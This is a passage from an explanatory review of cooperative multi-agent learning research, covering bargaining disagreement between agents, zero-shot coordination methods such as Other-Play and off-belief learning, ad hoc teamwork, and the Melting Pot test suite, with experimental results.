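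### Two fair outcomes and no agreement

The simpler bargaining problem is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Each round, both players choose a composer. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Neither player gains by defecting, so this is not a social dilemma, but the players still have to agree on a composer.

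A welfare function is a rule for ranking joint outcomes, and three well-known ones each favor a different solution here:

| Outcome | First player | Second player | Total | Worst-off player | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Both follow a fair coin toss | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
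| They choose differently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one developer trains an agent to maximize the total payoff, and another trains an agent to do the best for the worst-off player. The first agent always chooses Bach and the second always chooses Stravinsky, so they earn nothing because their choices never match. Two generous agents fail in the same way if the first player always chooses Stravinsky for its partner's sake and the second always chooses Bach to raise the total.

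Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. They consider only impartial welfare functions, which give the same answer if the players trade places. This excludes some selfish demands. For example, no impartial function would rank payoffs of (1, 11) above (15, 10). In the symmetric version of the game, where the payoffs are (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial function selects a fair coin toss, provided that both players can see the coin, but in the asymmetric game impartial functions still select different outcomes.

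The other bargaining problem is a variant of the Coin Game with two kinds of coin. The players can collect a Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and one gains more from it than the other. Only the player of the matching color can collect a Disagreement coin, and does so alone. The total payoff is highest if the players take only Cooperation coins. A welfare function that also values equality lets the player who gains less sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

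### How the agents from separate runs did

To compare the four games without choosing one idea of fairness, Stastny and colleagues gave each pair the best score it earned under any of the welfare functions in the experiment:

score = the highest value, over all welfare functions w, of (w of the pair's payoffs − w of failure) / (highest possible w − w of failure)

In Bach or Stravinsky, both players get zero if their choices don't match. Two agents that always choose Stravinsky reach only 4/5 of the best total, but the worse-off player gets 2, the most that the worse-off player can get, so the pair scores 1. Two agents that always choose Bach also score 1, and two that never match score 0.

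Agents from separate runs usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, including every pairing of separately trained LOLA agents in the prisoner's dilemma. In the bargaining problems, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together when both partners had the same welfare function, and much worse when their welfare functions differed.

The tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining Coin Game show how large the drop can be. Some had learned to maximize the total payoff, and others were inequity-averse, meaning their welfare function subtracted a penalty for unequal rewards. Separately trained pairs scored 0.82 if both maximized the total and 0.95 if both were inequity-averse. A mixed pair scored 0.12 when the total-maximizer played the first role, but 0.92 when the inequity-averse agent did.

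LOLA agents have no explicit welfare function, but in Bach or Stravinsky, different training runs settled on different composers, and agents from those runs failed to coordinate when paired. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all LOLA runs learned a fairly equal division. Stastny and colleagues sorted these runs into two groups, but agents paired across groups did only slightly worse than agents paired within a group.

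They also discarded some runs, including tit-for-tat agents that should have learned the outcome with the highest total payoff in Bach or Stravinsky but learned the one with equal payoffs. The large drop is therefore good evidence of what happens when two competent agents follow different norms, but weaker evidence of how often separate developers would end up with such agents.

### When fairness looks like defection

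Approximate Markov tit-for-tat punishes a partner only for what the partner gains by cheating. In Bach or Stravinsky, a partner that chooses the "wrong" composer gains nothing, so the agent never punishes it. The agent has no other way to respond, and each agent keeps making the same choice.

In the bargaining Coin Game, a partner gains by taking a Disagreement coin. An inequity-averse agent may take the coin as fair compensation for getting less from the shared coins. No one takes it under a policy that maximizes total reward, so an agent following that policy treats taking it as cheating and eventually punishes its partner. Lerer and Peysakhovich's original agent punished by acting selfishly for a while. Stastny and colleagues' harsher version switches to a policy that minimizes its partner's reward, for example by waiting so that no one can collect the shared coin.

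This probably also explains why the roles mattered so much. Only the player who gains less from the shared coins has compensation to claim. If that player is inequity-averse and its partner is not, it claims coins that its partner treats as stolen. In the reverse case, the better-off player would allow compensation, but the other never claims it, so there is nothing to punish.

Developers can create this kind of disagreement by measuring fairness differently. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found that existing fairness-based training methods wrongly encourage defection in asymmetric dilemmas because they try to equalize raw rewards. They instead account for the range of rewards available to each agent. An agent that still compares raw rewards could easily classify one trained this way as unfair.

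### Agents that can change their norm

Stastny and colleagues describe a norm as having three parts: policies that comply with it, a rule for deciding when someone has broken it, and policies for punishing violations. A norm-adaptive agent can follow different norms depending on what has happened in the game so far.

To build one, they gave approximate Markov tit-for-tat a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent picks a function from the list and plays accordingly. If its partner behaves unexpectedly, the agent checks whether the behavior would make sense under another function on the list. If so, it draws again from the list and does not punish. If no function explains the behavior, the agent treats it as defection and punishes as before.

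In Bach or Stravinsky, two such agents that accept either outcome have an even chance of matching each time they draw. If they notice a mismatch after one round, they lose one round on average before they agree. The same is true if only one of them is flexible. In the experiments, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no welfare function in common.

Flexibility also helped in the bargaining Coin Game, where the worst pairing had scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.91 when the total-maximizer in that pair also accepted the inequity-averse norm, and to 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent was the flexible one instead. Two flexible agents scored 0.91.

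These agents had a lot of help, however. Each knew its partner's rewards, and the researchers had given it a short list of welfare functions that included the one its partner was using. If a stranger followed a norm not on the list, the agent would presumably still mistake it for a defector.

### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent gives way to a stubborn one. In the coordination game Bach or Stravinsky, if the first player accepts either composer and the second accepts only Stravinsky, they settle on Stravinsky, and the first player gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have received for Bach. A developer who expects other agents to be flexible therefore does best by building a stubborn one, but if every developer does this, the agents earn nothing.

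Better design cannot entirely remove this problem. Suppose one pair of policies leads to Bach, another leads to Stravinsky, and both pairs are equilibria. If the first player uses its Bach policy while the second uses its Stravinsky policy, the first player cannot earn more than 2. Otherwise, it would gain by switching to its Bach policy when the players were supposed to follow the Stravinsky pair, and that pair would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second player cannot earn more than 1. Together they earn at most 3 per round, compared with 4 or 5 if they agree. To do better, at least one player needs a policy that its partner can exploit.

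Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off in a more recent experiment with the game Chicken. Each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash, while a player who swerves alone gets 1 and the other gets 4. They tested two versions of DUOS, their learned rule for updating a policy, one trained on the prisoner's dilemma and the other on Chicken. Both played against M-FOS, a shaping method that had trained only against naive learners and almost always drove straight. The version trained on the prisoner's dilemma did not yield and earned 0.11 per round. The version trained on Chicken yielded and earned 0.98, but this raised M-FOS's earnings from 0.30 to 3.87. Across the tournament, yielding raised DUOS's average score from 1.81 to 2.11 but moved it from first place to third, because agents that drove straight gained even more.

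*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) treats the choice of learning method as a game between developers. The agents used LOLA or a related method and could predict each other's choices, which makes cooperation possible even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Hutter varied how large a learning step each LOLA agent expected its partner to take. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation paid 30, agents with different settings mostly earned 28 to 30 each. In Chicken, an agent with a setting of 3 averaged 33 against a partner with a setting of 1, which averaged 10, and 39 against a partner with a setting of 10, which averaged 1. The agents learned together from the start, so the experiment did not test finished policies. Still, the difference in design did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma but decided who had to yield in Chicken, which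 is consistent with Stastny and colleagues' results.

### Selfish learners of other designs

A reciprocator may also meet a learner that does not try to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues entered LOLA in a round-robin tournament against several older learning algorithms. Two of these were forms of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. Another gradually shifted its policy toward the actions that had produced the highest rewards, and a variant adjusted its learning speed depending on whether it was winning. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it finished near the middle.

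Foerster and colleagues tried to exploit LOLA with a version that models its partner as a LOLA learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, this version earned −1.17 per round and ordinary LOLA earned −1.14. Both did worse than two ordinary LOLA agents playing each other, which earned −1.04 each. The researchers warned that a broader search might still find a way to exploit LOLA, and M-FOS later exploited it.

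A high average in a tournament can come from cooperating with other learners or from exploiting them. Lee and colleagues report the payoffs for each pair in their prisoner's dilemma tournament, where mutual cooperation gave each player 3 per round. LOLA scored 2.90 with a naive learner, which scored 2.60, so the two mostly cooperated. M-FOS exploited the same learner, scoring 3.88 to its 1.08.

Shaping methods generally did badly when paired with one another. M-FOS and Shaper, for example, earned 1.42 and 1.35. The best pair of different shaping methods was LOLA and DUOS, which earned 2.76 and 2.58. DUOS earned 2.93 when paired with DUOS agents, some of them from other training runs.

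Unfamiliar partners don't account for all of the low scores. M-FOS and Shaper also did much worse than DUOS when paired with copies of themselves, and the scores are averages over all 50 matches, including the early ones in which some agents were still learning from a random start.

### Teaching a standard learner to cooperate

Morri and colleagues designed an agent to make such learners cooperate. Their method, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, starts from the agent's Q-function, which estimates the total reward it can expect from each combination of its own action and its partner's. The agent sees only its own rewards, so it estimates its partner's by calculating what it would earn if the two had swapped actions.

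For this, the agent needs to know how its partner is likely to respond, and a network trained on the partner's past behavior predicts this. If a is the agent's action, b is its partner's, b̂(a) is the predicted response to a, and s is the state of the game, the cooperative Q-function is

Q_C(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) + α Q(s, b̂(a), a)

where α sets how much weight the partner's interests get. Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives a second Q-function, which rewards the agent for harming its partner. The agent learns one policy from each.

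A single round of Morri and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma shows why the agent needs both. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a player that defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. When α is 1, the cooperative policy adds its partner's payoff to its own. If the agent expects its partner to defect, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2, so it cooperates even with a defector. When Morri and colleagues paired this always-cooperative version with a learner trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the PPO learner earned 3.7 per round and the agent earned 0.7.

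The full agent switches between a cooperative policy and a harmful one. At each step, it compares the value of its partner's actual move with the value it would expect if the partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy, and adds any shortfall to a running total. Good behavior by the partner can reduce this total but never push it below zero, so a partner cannot build up credit for later defections. When the total passes a threshold, the agent follows its harmful policy for a fixed number of steps, resets the total and returns to cooperation. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat works similarly but requires access to the partner's rewards.

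In one experiment, Morri and colleagues trained both policies in self-play, froze them, and paired the agent with a PPO learner it had never encountered. In another, the agent had no prior training and learned alongside the PPO learner. They used three games, including the Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, hunting together gives the highest reward, but hunting alone brings a loss. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other player receives it minus 2. The table gives the players' combined reward at the end of training.

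| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | PPO with frozen agent | PPO with learning agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The frozen agent's results are strong evidence that a fixed form of reciprocity can work with an unfamiliar learner. PPO had to learn only that defecting led to punishment, and did not need to be cooperative or share any convention with the agent. But this means the partner adapted to the agent. A partner with a frozen policy would not learn from being punished, and Morri and colleagues did not test one. PPO was also the only outside algorithm they paired with the agent, and every game had two players.

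Trading places also assumes that both players rank the outcomes in the same way, each from its own side. This holds in the prisoner's dilemma even if the two players' payoffs differ in size, but not in Bach or Stravinsky, where each player would wrongly conclude that its own favorite was best for both. The first player would think its partner also gets 4 from Bach, when the partner gets 1. The second would think its partner gets only 1 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky.

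Punishment helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup in which players can zap each other out of the game for five rounds. Two PPO learners earned a combined reward of about 14. A PPO learner paired with the switching agent, which learned alongside it, reached 16, and one paired with the always-cooperative version reached 18. This ranking is uncertain because there were only five runs and they varied widely. The switching agent got its partner to clean somewhat more, but it also attempted about twice as many zaps as the always-cooperative version, and a zapped player cannot clean.

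## Why do agents that share a goal still fail with strangers?

Agents can fail to cooperate even when their interests are identical. In Stastny and colleagues' bargaining problems, players preferred different outcomes, so cooperation could fail because one of them held out for its favorite. Common-interest games rule this out by giving every player the same reward. Even in these games, agents from separate training runs often score far lower together than they do with their own training partners.

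### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever. If they pull the same one, they get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1 and the tenth has a reward of 0.9. The players share no names or positions for the levers, so they can tell the levers apart only by their rewards.

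Self-play training settles by chance on one of the nine levers that pay 1. Players trained together then earn 1 every time. Players from two separate runs match only if both runs settled on the same lever, about one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average. They would do much better with the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one with that payoff and both can find it independently. Self-play never settles on it, since a pair that trains together can earn more with any other lever.

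### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, changes what agents maximize in training. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected reward when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here φ is a random relabeling of the game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged, φ(π₂) is the second player's policy after that relabeling, and E_φ is the average over all such relabelings. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers and leaves the tenth in place. If both policies choose the same one of the nine, the shuffle moves the second player's choice to a random one of the nine, and the pair earns 1/9 on average. If both choose the tenth lever, the shuffle has no effect and they earn 0.9. By choosing the tenth lever, Other-Play gives up 0.1 with the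 training partner to gain about 0.79 with a stranger.

To train larger networks this way, researchers show each agent its own randomly relabeled version of the game in every episode. They have to know beforehand which relabelings leave the game unchanged. In the card game Hanabi, these are the permutations of the five colors. Hanabi players try to build a stack of cards from 1 to 5 in each color, for a maximum score of 25.

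Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. They also tested a version in which the network learned to predict whether each of its cards was playable. For every version, they trained 12 agents, using three random seeds for each of four network designs, and paired them with one another.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
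| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 |

The last column is the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. For a two-player game, the cross-play score of runs A and B is

½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

where A₁ is the policy that run A learned for the first player, B₂ is the policy that run B learned for the second, and so on. The gap is the average self-play score minus the average of this quantity over all pairs of different runs.

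Other-Play barely lowered the agents' scores with their training partners and greatly improved their scores with others. The plain SAD agents had learned conventions that unfamiliar partners could not guess. One of them hinted a particular color to tell its partner to discard its first card, and an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Other-Play prevents conventions that depend on a particular color, but not those that treat all colors alike. One Other-Play agent used every color hint to tell its partner to play its fifth card. Shuffling the colors does not affect this convention, and the agent did badly with others.

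*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* identifies a more basic problem. The Other-Play objective can have several equally good but incompatible solutions, and separate runs may find different ones. This may account for some of the 8.61-point gap in the table. The paper adds a rule for breaking ties and proves that the result is optimal if developers can share a learning algorithm but not labels for the game. But every developer has to use the same arbitrary rule, which amounts to agreeing on a convention in advance. The paper therefore proposes a stricter test in which developers may share only the general idea of an algorithm, not code, parameters or random seeds.

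### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead limits what an agent may infer from its partner's actions. The agent learns to act as if all past moves came from a fixed base policy and all future moves will come from the policy it is now learning. If the base policy is random, past moves reveal only what the rules guarantee, for example that a card hinted as green is green. Suppose Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right, loses 10 if he is wrong, and gains 0.5 if he declines to guess. Alice can turn on a light at no loss, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a gain of 1. Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10 with their own partners, but about half the pairs from different runs have opposite codes and lose 10. With off-belief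 learning, Bob treats the light as random. Guessing would then earn 0 on average, so he declines, and Alice does best by removing the barrier, which earns 10 − 5 = 5.

Hu and colleagues proved that each base policy leads to only one solution, so in principle separate runs all learn the same policy. They can also repeat the process, using the first (level-1) policy as the base for a level-2 agent, which assumes that its partner plays sensibly and shares useful facts. In Hanabi, level-1 agents scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, and level-4 agents scored 24.10 and 23.76. By Fukushima and Puphal's measure, level-1 agents relied very little on conventions, with expected and actual failures differing by only about 1.6 percentage points.

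### Partners who agreed on nothing

These cross-play scores come from zero-shot coordination, where both sides use an agreed training method. In ad hoc teamwork, the partner may be anyone. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, compare it to strangers in a foreign park who run to help an injured cyclist. They all want the same thing, but they may not share a language, and nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training. To test an agent, Stone and colleagues propose swapping it for a random member of a team that can do the task. The designer cannot change the other members, who may not know they are on a team.

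An agent that does well in zero-shot coordination can fail completely at ad hoc teamwork, which is much closer to meeting a stranger. In the lever game, for example, an Other-Play agent pulls the lever with a reward of 0.9. Self-play agents never pull that lever, so the two never match. An agent paired with self-play partners would do better to pull any of the other nine levers, although its average reward would still be only 1/9.

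Hanabi agents show the same difference. In the 2021 experiments by Hu and colleagues, Other-Play agents averaged 21.77 with one another, but only 4.05 with an agent whose training had included an early bonus for color hints and 8.55 with one that imitated human games. Level-4 off-belief agents scored 21.78 and 16.76 with these two partners. But with an ordinary Other-Play agent they scored 14.46, compared with 22.81 for Other-Play agents, so neither method was best with every partner.

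An agent in an ad hoc team can also learn about its partner during the game. In *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) used ten levers, each with a reward of 1, and let the players pull twice, showing each what the other had pulled the first time. They trained agents with five partners, each of which always pulled a different lever, and then tested them with partners for all ten. An ordinary agent scored 1.2 in training but 0.6 in the test, because it had not learned to follow a partner to any of the other five levers. Hammond and colleagues shuffled the levers while training their own agent, so that its five partners seemed to use all ten, and it scored 1.1 in both training and the test.

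Other-Play uses the same kind of shuffling to keep an agent from forming a convention, whereas Hammond and colleagues use it to teach an agent to follow its partner's convention. But they tested the agent only with partners that never changed levers. Two agents that each copy the other's last choice would swap levers and fail to match again.

### Unfamiliar situations

A gap between self-play and cross-play scores can have causes other than incompatible conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) studied the popular test game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup for a shared reward. In one kitchen, agents scored 163 with their training partners and 59 with agents from other training runs. Gessler and colleagues suspected that small differences in movement or timing put agents in situations they had never encountered.

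To test this, they started further self-play from situations that had arisen when agents from different runs played together. No agent trained with a partner from another run, so none could learn another run's conventions. In that kitchen, the cross-play score rose to 140 and the self-play score to 184. In another kitchen, the gap between the two scores shrank from 61 points to 8. Inexperience therefore explains much of the failure in Overcooked, but not all of it, since a gap of 71 points remained in a third kitchen.

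Gessler and colleagues then designed OvercookedV2 so that broader experience would not be enough. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and usually only one of them can see the recipe. In some kitchens, that cook can take a penalty to reveal the recipe by pressing a button. In others, the cooks find out only after a delivery whether the dish was right, or one has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other uses. The table gives self-play and cross-play scores for the simplest kitchen of each kind. Scores can be negative because of penalties, such as the one for pressing the button.

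| Training method | Recipe button | Feedback after delivery | Inference from ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play from saved situations | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

None of the methods closed the gap between agents' scores with their training partners and their scores with strangers. Self-play agents had learned codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and with a stranger they often stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions, had the smallest gaps of the methods tested. But a small gap means little if both scores are low, since agents that never deliver anything would have no gap.

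### More recent results

Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) have since nearly closed the gap in the kitchen where one cook has to infer the recipe. Their method, MATE, described in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, extends Other-Play by showing each agent which parts of the scene its partner's network is attending to and by training the agents to attend to the same relevant objects. MATE agents scored 143.3 in self-play and 132.2 in cross-play.

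Part of the improvement on the 2025 results came from a simpler change, centering each agent's view on the agent itself. With this change, Benintendi and colleagues found that Other-Play alone scored 116.8 in cross-play, up from 47. Under the original view, agents had also developed conventions based on fixed positions in the kitchen, which shuffling the ingredients did not prevent.

Benintendi and colleagues also tested a game in which no choice stands out. After seven rounds of pointing, two players must pick the same card out of five. Other-Play agents did no better than chance, even with their training partners, because the method removes arbitrary preferences but gives the agents no way to agree on a card. MATE agents matched 82% of the time across runs. But a MATE agent needs its partner to share attention in a compatible form, which a stranger built by another method probably would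 not do.

Most of this research treats agents trained from different random seeds as stand-ins for agents from different developers. In August 2026, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* tested this assumption for Other-Play in the cooperative card game Yokai. The researchers wrote 22 implementations that differed in network design and technical details such as the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. They discarded the 11 whose agents averaged below 5 with their own training partners. Agents from the remaining 11 averaged 4.85 (95% CI 4.75 to 4.94) when paired across implementations and 4.89 (95% CI 4.61 to 5.17) when paired with other seeds of the same implementation, so the small difference could easily be chance.

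This is good evidence that the technical details the researchers varied made little difference among competent Other-Play agents in Yokai. It does not show that Other-Play agents can work with strangers in general, because both partners used the same method and the same underlying learning algorithm, and one team wrote all the implementations. Discarding half of those implementations also removed the incompetent partners that an agent might meet outside the experiment.

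Language models also rely on arbitrary conventions, even though they can read a description of the game and reason about it. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave several models the cat-and-dog game and told them to aim for high scores with independently developed partners. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning of the light was more natural, but it used the light anyway, with "on" meaning cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean dog. Pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by removing the barrier.

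More capable models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-14B usually found the safe solution, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than the older GPT-5.2. When Hayler and colleagues added a short written rule against relying on arbitrary conventions, the models consistently removed the barrier, but it also made them too cautious in games where they needed to establish a convention during play. The rule also depends on developers agreeing to use it, so it solves the problem for zero-shot coordination but not for ad hoc teamwork.

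### Telling miscoordination from selfishness

In all these games, partners received the same reward, so selfishness cannot explain why they failed. A low score with a stranger in a social dilemma therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent is selfish. It helps to check whether either agent gained, because an agent that successfully exploits a cooperator earns more than it would from mutual cooperation, whereas players who pull different levers both earn nothing. If neither agent gained at the other's expense, incompatible conventions or unfamiliar situations are more likely causes.

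Retaliation makes it harder to judge why agents fail together, because two reciprocators that mistake each other's conventions for defection can earn as little as two defectors. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at what each agent did before the first punishment.

An agent can succeed in a common-interest game without valuing its partner's reward. Suppose it gives weight w to its partner's reward and 1 − w to its own. In a common-interest game such as Hanabi, both players receive the same reward r, so the agent maximizes (1 − w)r + wr, which equals r for any w. We therefore cannot infer w from its Hanabi score.

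In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma from the worked example, w does affect whether the agent cooperates. If the partner cooperates, cooperating gives both players 2, while defecting gives the agent 4 and its partner −2. The agent values cooperation at 2 and defection at 4(1 − w) − 2w, or 4 − 6w, so it prefers to cooperate only if w is greater than one third. An agent with w = 0 could be an excellent partner in Hanabi and still defect here.

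## How does Melting Pot test trained agents against unfamiliar co-players?

Most of the games in Melting Pot, a test suite that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2021, mix shared and conflicting interests, unlike Hanabi and Overcooked. The first version had 21 game worlds and more than 85 tests (Google DeepMind, 2021). *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 worlds and over 250 tests.

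### The protocol

Researchers train agents in a substrate, a game world with a map, objects and rules but no players. They may use any method and train for as long as they like. In the test, these agents, called the focal population, play alongside a background population of bots they did not encounter in training. A substrate and a background population together make up a scenario. Because the agents trained in the same substrate and do not learn during the test, a fall in their score comes from the unfamiliar co-players.

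The score is the average return of the focal players:

R̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

The sum runs over all players in the game. Rᵢ is player i's total reward in an episode, cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot, and m is the number of focal players. E is the average over many episodes, each with players newly drawn at random from the two populations. Because each focal player is drawn separately, a population cannot rely on a fixed division of labor. In Cleanup, for example, all the focal players drawn might be agents that learned to eat rather than clean.

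The score counts only the focal agents' rewards, not the bots'. In the 2021 version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets nothing. Two focal agents add 6 to the focal total if they cooperate with each other, but only 4 if one exploits the other. With a cooperative bot, a focal agent adds 3 by cooperating and 4 by exploiting it. A population therefore scores highest if it cooperates internally and exploits any bots it can. Leibo and colleagues make the same point about a scenario in which two bots that always cooperate join six focal agents. The focal agents benefit from defecting against the bots, as long as they can tell them apart from other focal agents.

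Researchers have since used Melting Pot's design to test newer kinds of agents. *Bidirectional Distillation* (2025) tested a newer training method on five Melting Pot tasks. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applied the same separation of world and population to agents built on language models.

### Residents and visitors

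Melting Pot varies the proportion of trained agents, called focal agents, to unfamiliar bots. Leibo and colleagues explain why with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars, which cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots, and the test is whether they continue to cooperate as they did in training when a few bots are present. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and a focal agent often has to work out how they behave and fit in.

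In one visitor scenario, three focal agents join four bots in a seven-player version of Cleanup. All four bots eat for 250 steps, then clean for 250 steps, and repeat this cycle. An agent that stops cleaning for good after the first apparent defection would treat the bots as free riders. It would do much better by taking turns with them, starting with cleaning.

Melting Pot also includes a universalization test, in which every player is a copy of one focal agent, so no co-player is unfamiliar. The test shows what would happen if everyone behaved as that agent does. Free riders do badly, and so do specialists that depend on others to do a different job.

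### Making the bots

Leibo and colleagues trained the bots with reinforcement learning too, but bots have an easier task than focal agents. A designer can reward a bot directly for any event in the game, such as picking up a resource that represents defection, while focal agents have to learn from pixels and the game's ordinary rewards.

To build bots that cooperate conditionally, the researchers first trained a single network to pursue several goals, such as cleaning and eating, by switching its goal at random and rewarding it for following the current one. In the test, a short script chooses the goal. In Cleanup, for example, one bot's script makes it clean if at least one other player is cleaning and eat otherwise. The researchers watched each candidate play 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and rejected any that did not behave as intended.

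A small change to a bot's script can change the focal agents' best response. Another Cleanup bot cleans only if at least two other players are cleaning. Two cleaners are usually enough, but if one of two focal agents stops cleaning after the bot joins them, the bot stops too, and the remaining agent cannot keep the water clean enough alone. The six focal agents therefore do best when two of them keep cleaning alongside the bot.

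Some bots imitate a social skill that their designers did not know how to train. In one game, each orchard has two entrances, so two players have to share an orchard, guard one entrance each and avoid overharvesting. Agents rarely learn to trust each other this far, so Leibo and colleagues penalized the bots in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the orchard. Each bot then guarded one side and harvested only there, much as a trustworthy partner would.

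### What different agents would score

The two-player prisoner's dilemma in Melting Pot 2.0 has ten scenarios, several of which include reciprocators. Players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" resources until one of them fires a beam that starts an encounter. The resources a player carries determine how it plays in the encounter. Neither player can see what the other is carrying, so an agent can anticipate its partner's play only by watching what the partner collects. Each player gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0.

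Agapiou and colleagues expect trained agents to have more than 50 encounters per episode. The table shows what three simple agents would earn in exactly 50 encounters if every choice were pure cooperation or pure defection. The grim reciprocator cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for the rest of the episode.

| Focal agent | Unconditional cooperator | Constant defector | Grim reciprocator | Tit-for-tat |
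| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish (always defects) | 250 | 50 | 54 | 54 |
| Unconditionally cooperative | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Reciprocating (tit-for-tat) | 150 | 49 | 150 | 150 |

Actual scores would be less extreme because players start each encounter with one resource of each kind. A player that collects five cooperate resources therefore plays six parts cooperation to one part defection, and two such players earn 2.84 each.

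Averaged over these four bots, the reciprocating agent earns about 125, the unconditional cooperator 112.5 and the selfish agent 102. But the ranking depends on which bots the designer includes. If the only bots were the unconditional cooperator and the constant defector, the selfish agent would come first with 150, ahead of the reciprocating agent with 99.5. If the bots were all unconditional cooperators or reciprocators, constant defection would earn the most once about half were unconditional cooperators.

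Probing the partner with one early defection lowers the agent's score by only 1 point over 50 encounters with tit-for-tat. Against a grim reciprocator, it lowers the score by about 97 points, because the bot never cooperates again and the agent can at best switch to defection. Agapiou and colleagues warn that an agent cannot tell in advance which kind of reciprocator it has met, so they recommend cooperating with both.

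Another bot defects until its partner punishes it, then switches to tit-for-tat. An unconditional cooperator would earn nothing from this bot, but an agent that retaliates and then returns to cooperation could earn nearly 3 per encounter from then on. Retaliation can therefore win this bot's cooperation, whereas against a constant defector it only limits the agent's losses.

### The 2021 results

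Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, a standard method; V-MPO, a newer method that had done well in single-player tasks; and OPRE, designed for games with several players. They trained selfish agents to maximize their own reward, and prosocial agents, which shared their rewards, to maximize the group's average. Each group trained for a billion steps, but only once per game, which means that small differences in their results mean little.

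V-MPO had the best average score across all the games. The table shows its average return per focal agent in three social dilemmas. Harvest here has sixteen players, and its greedy bots overharvest and knock other players out with a beam.

| Game | Company | Selfish V-MPO | Prosocial V-MPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Training partners only | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| | Two unconditional cooperators join six agents | 10.8 | 13.8 |
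| | Two defectors join six agents | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| | One agent visits seven unconditional cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 |
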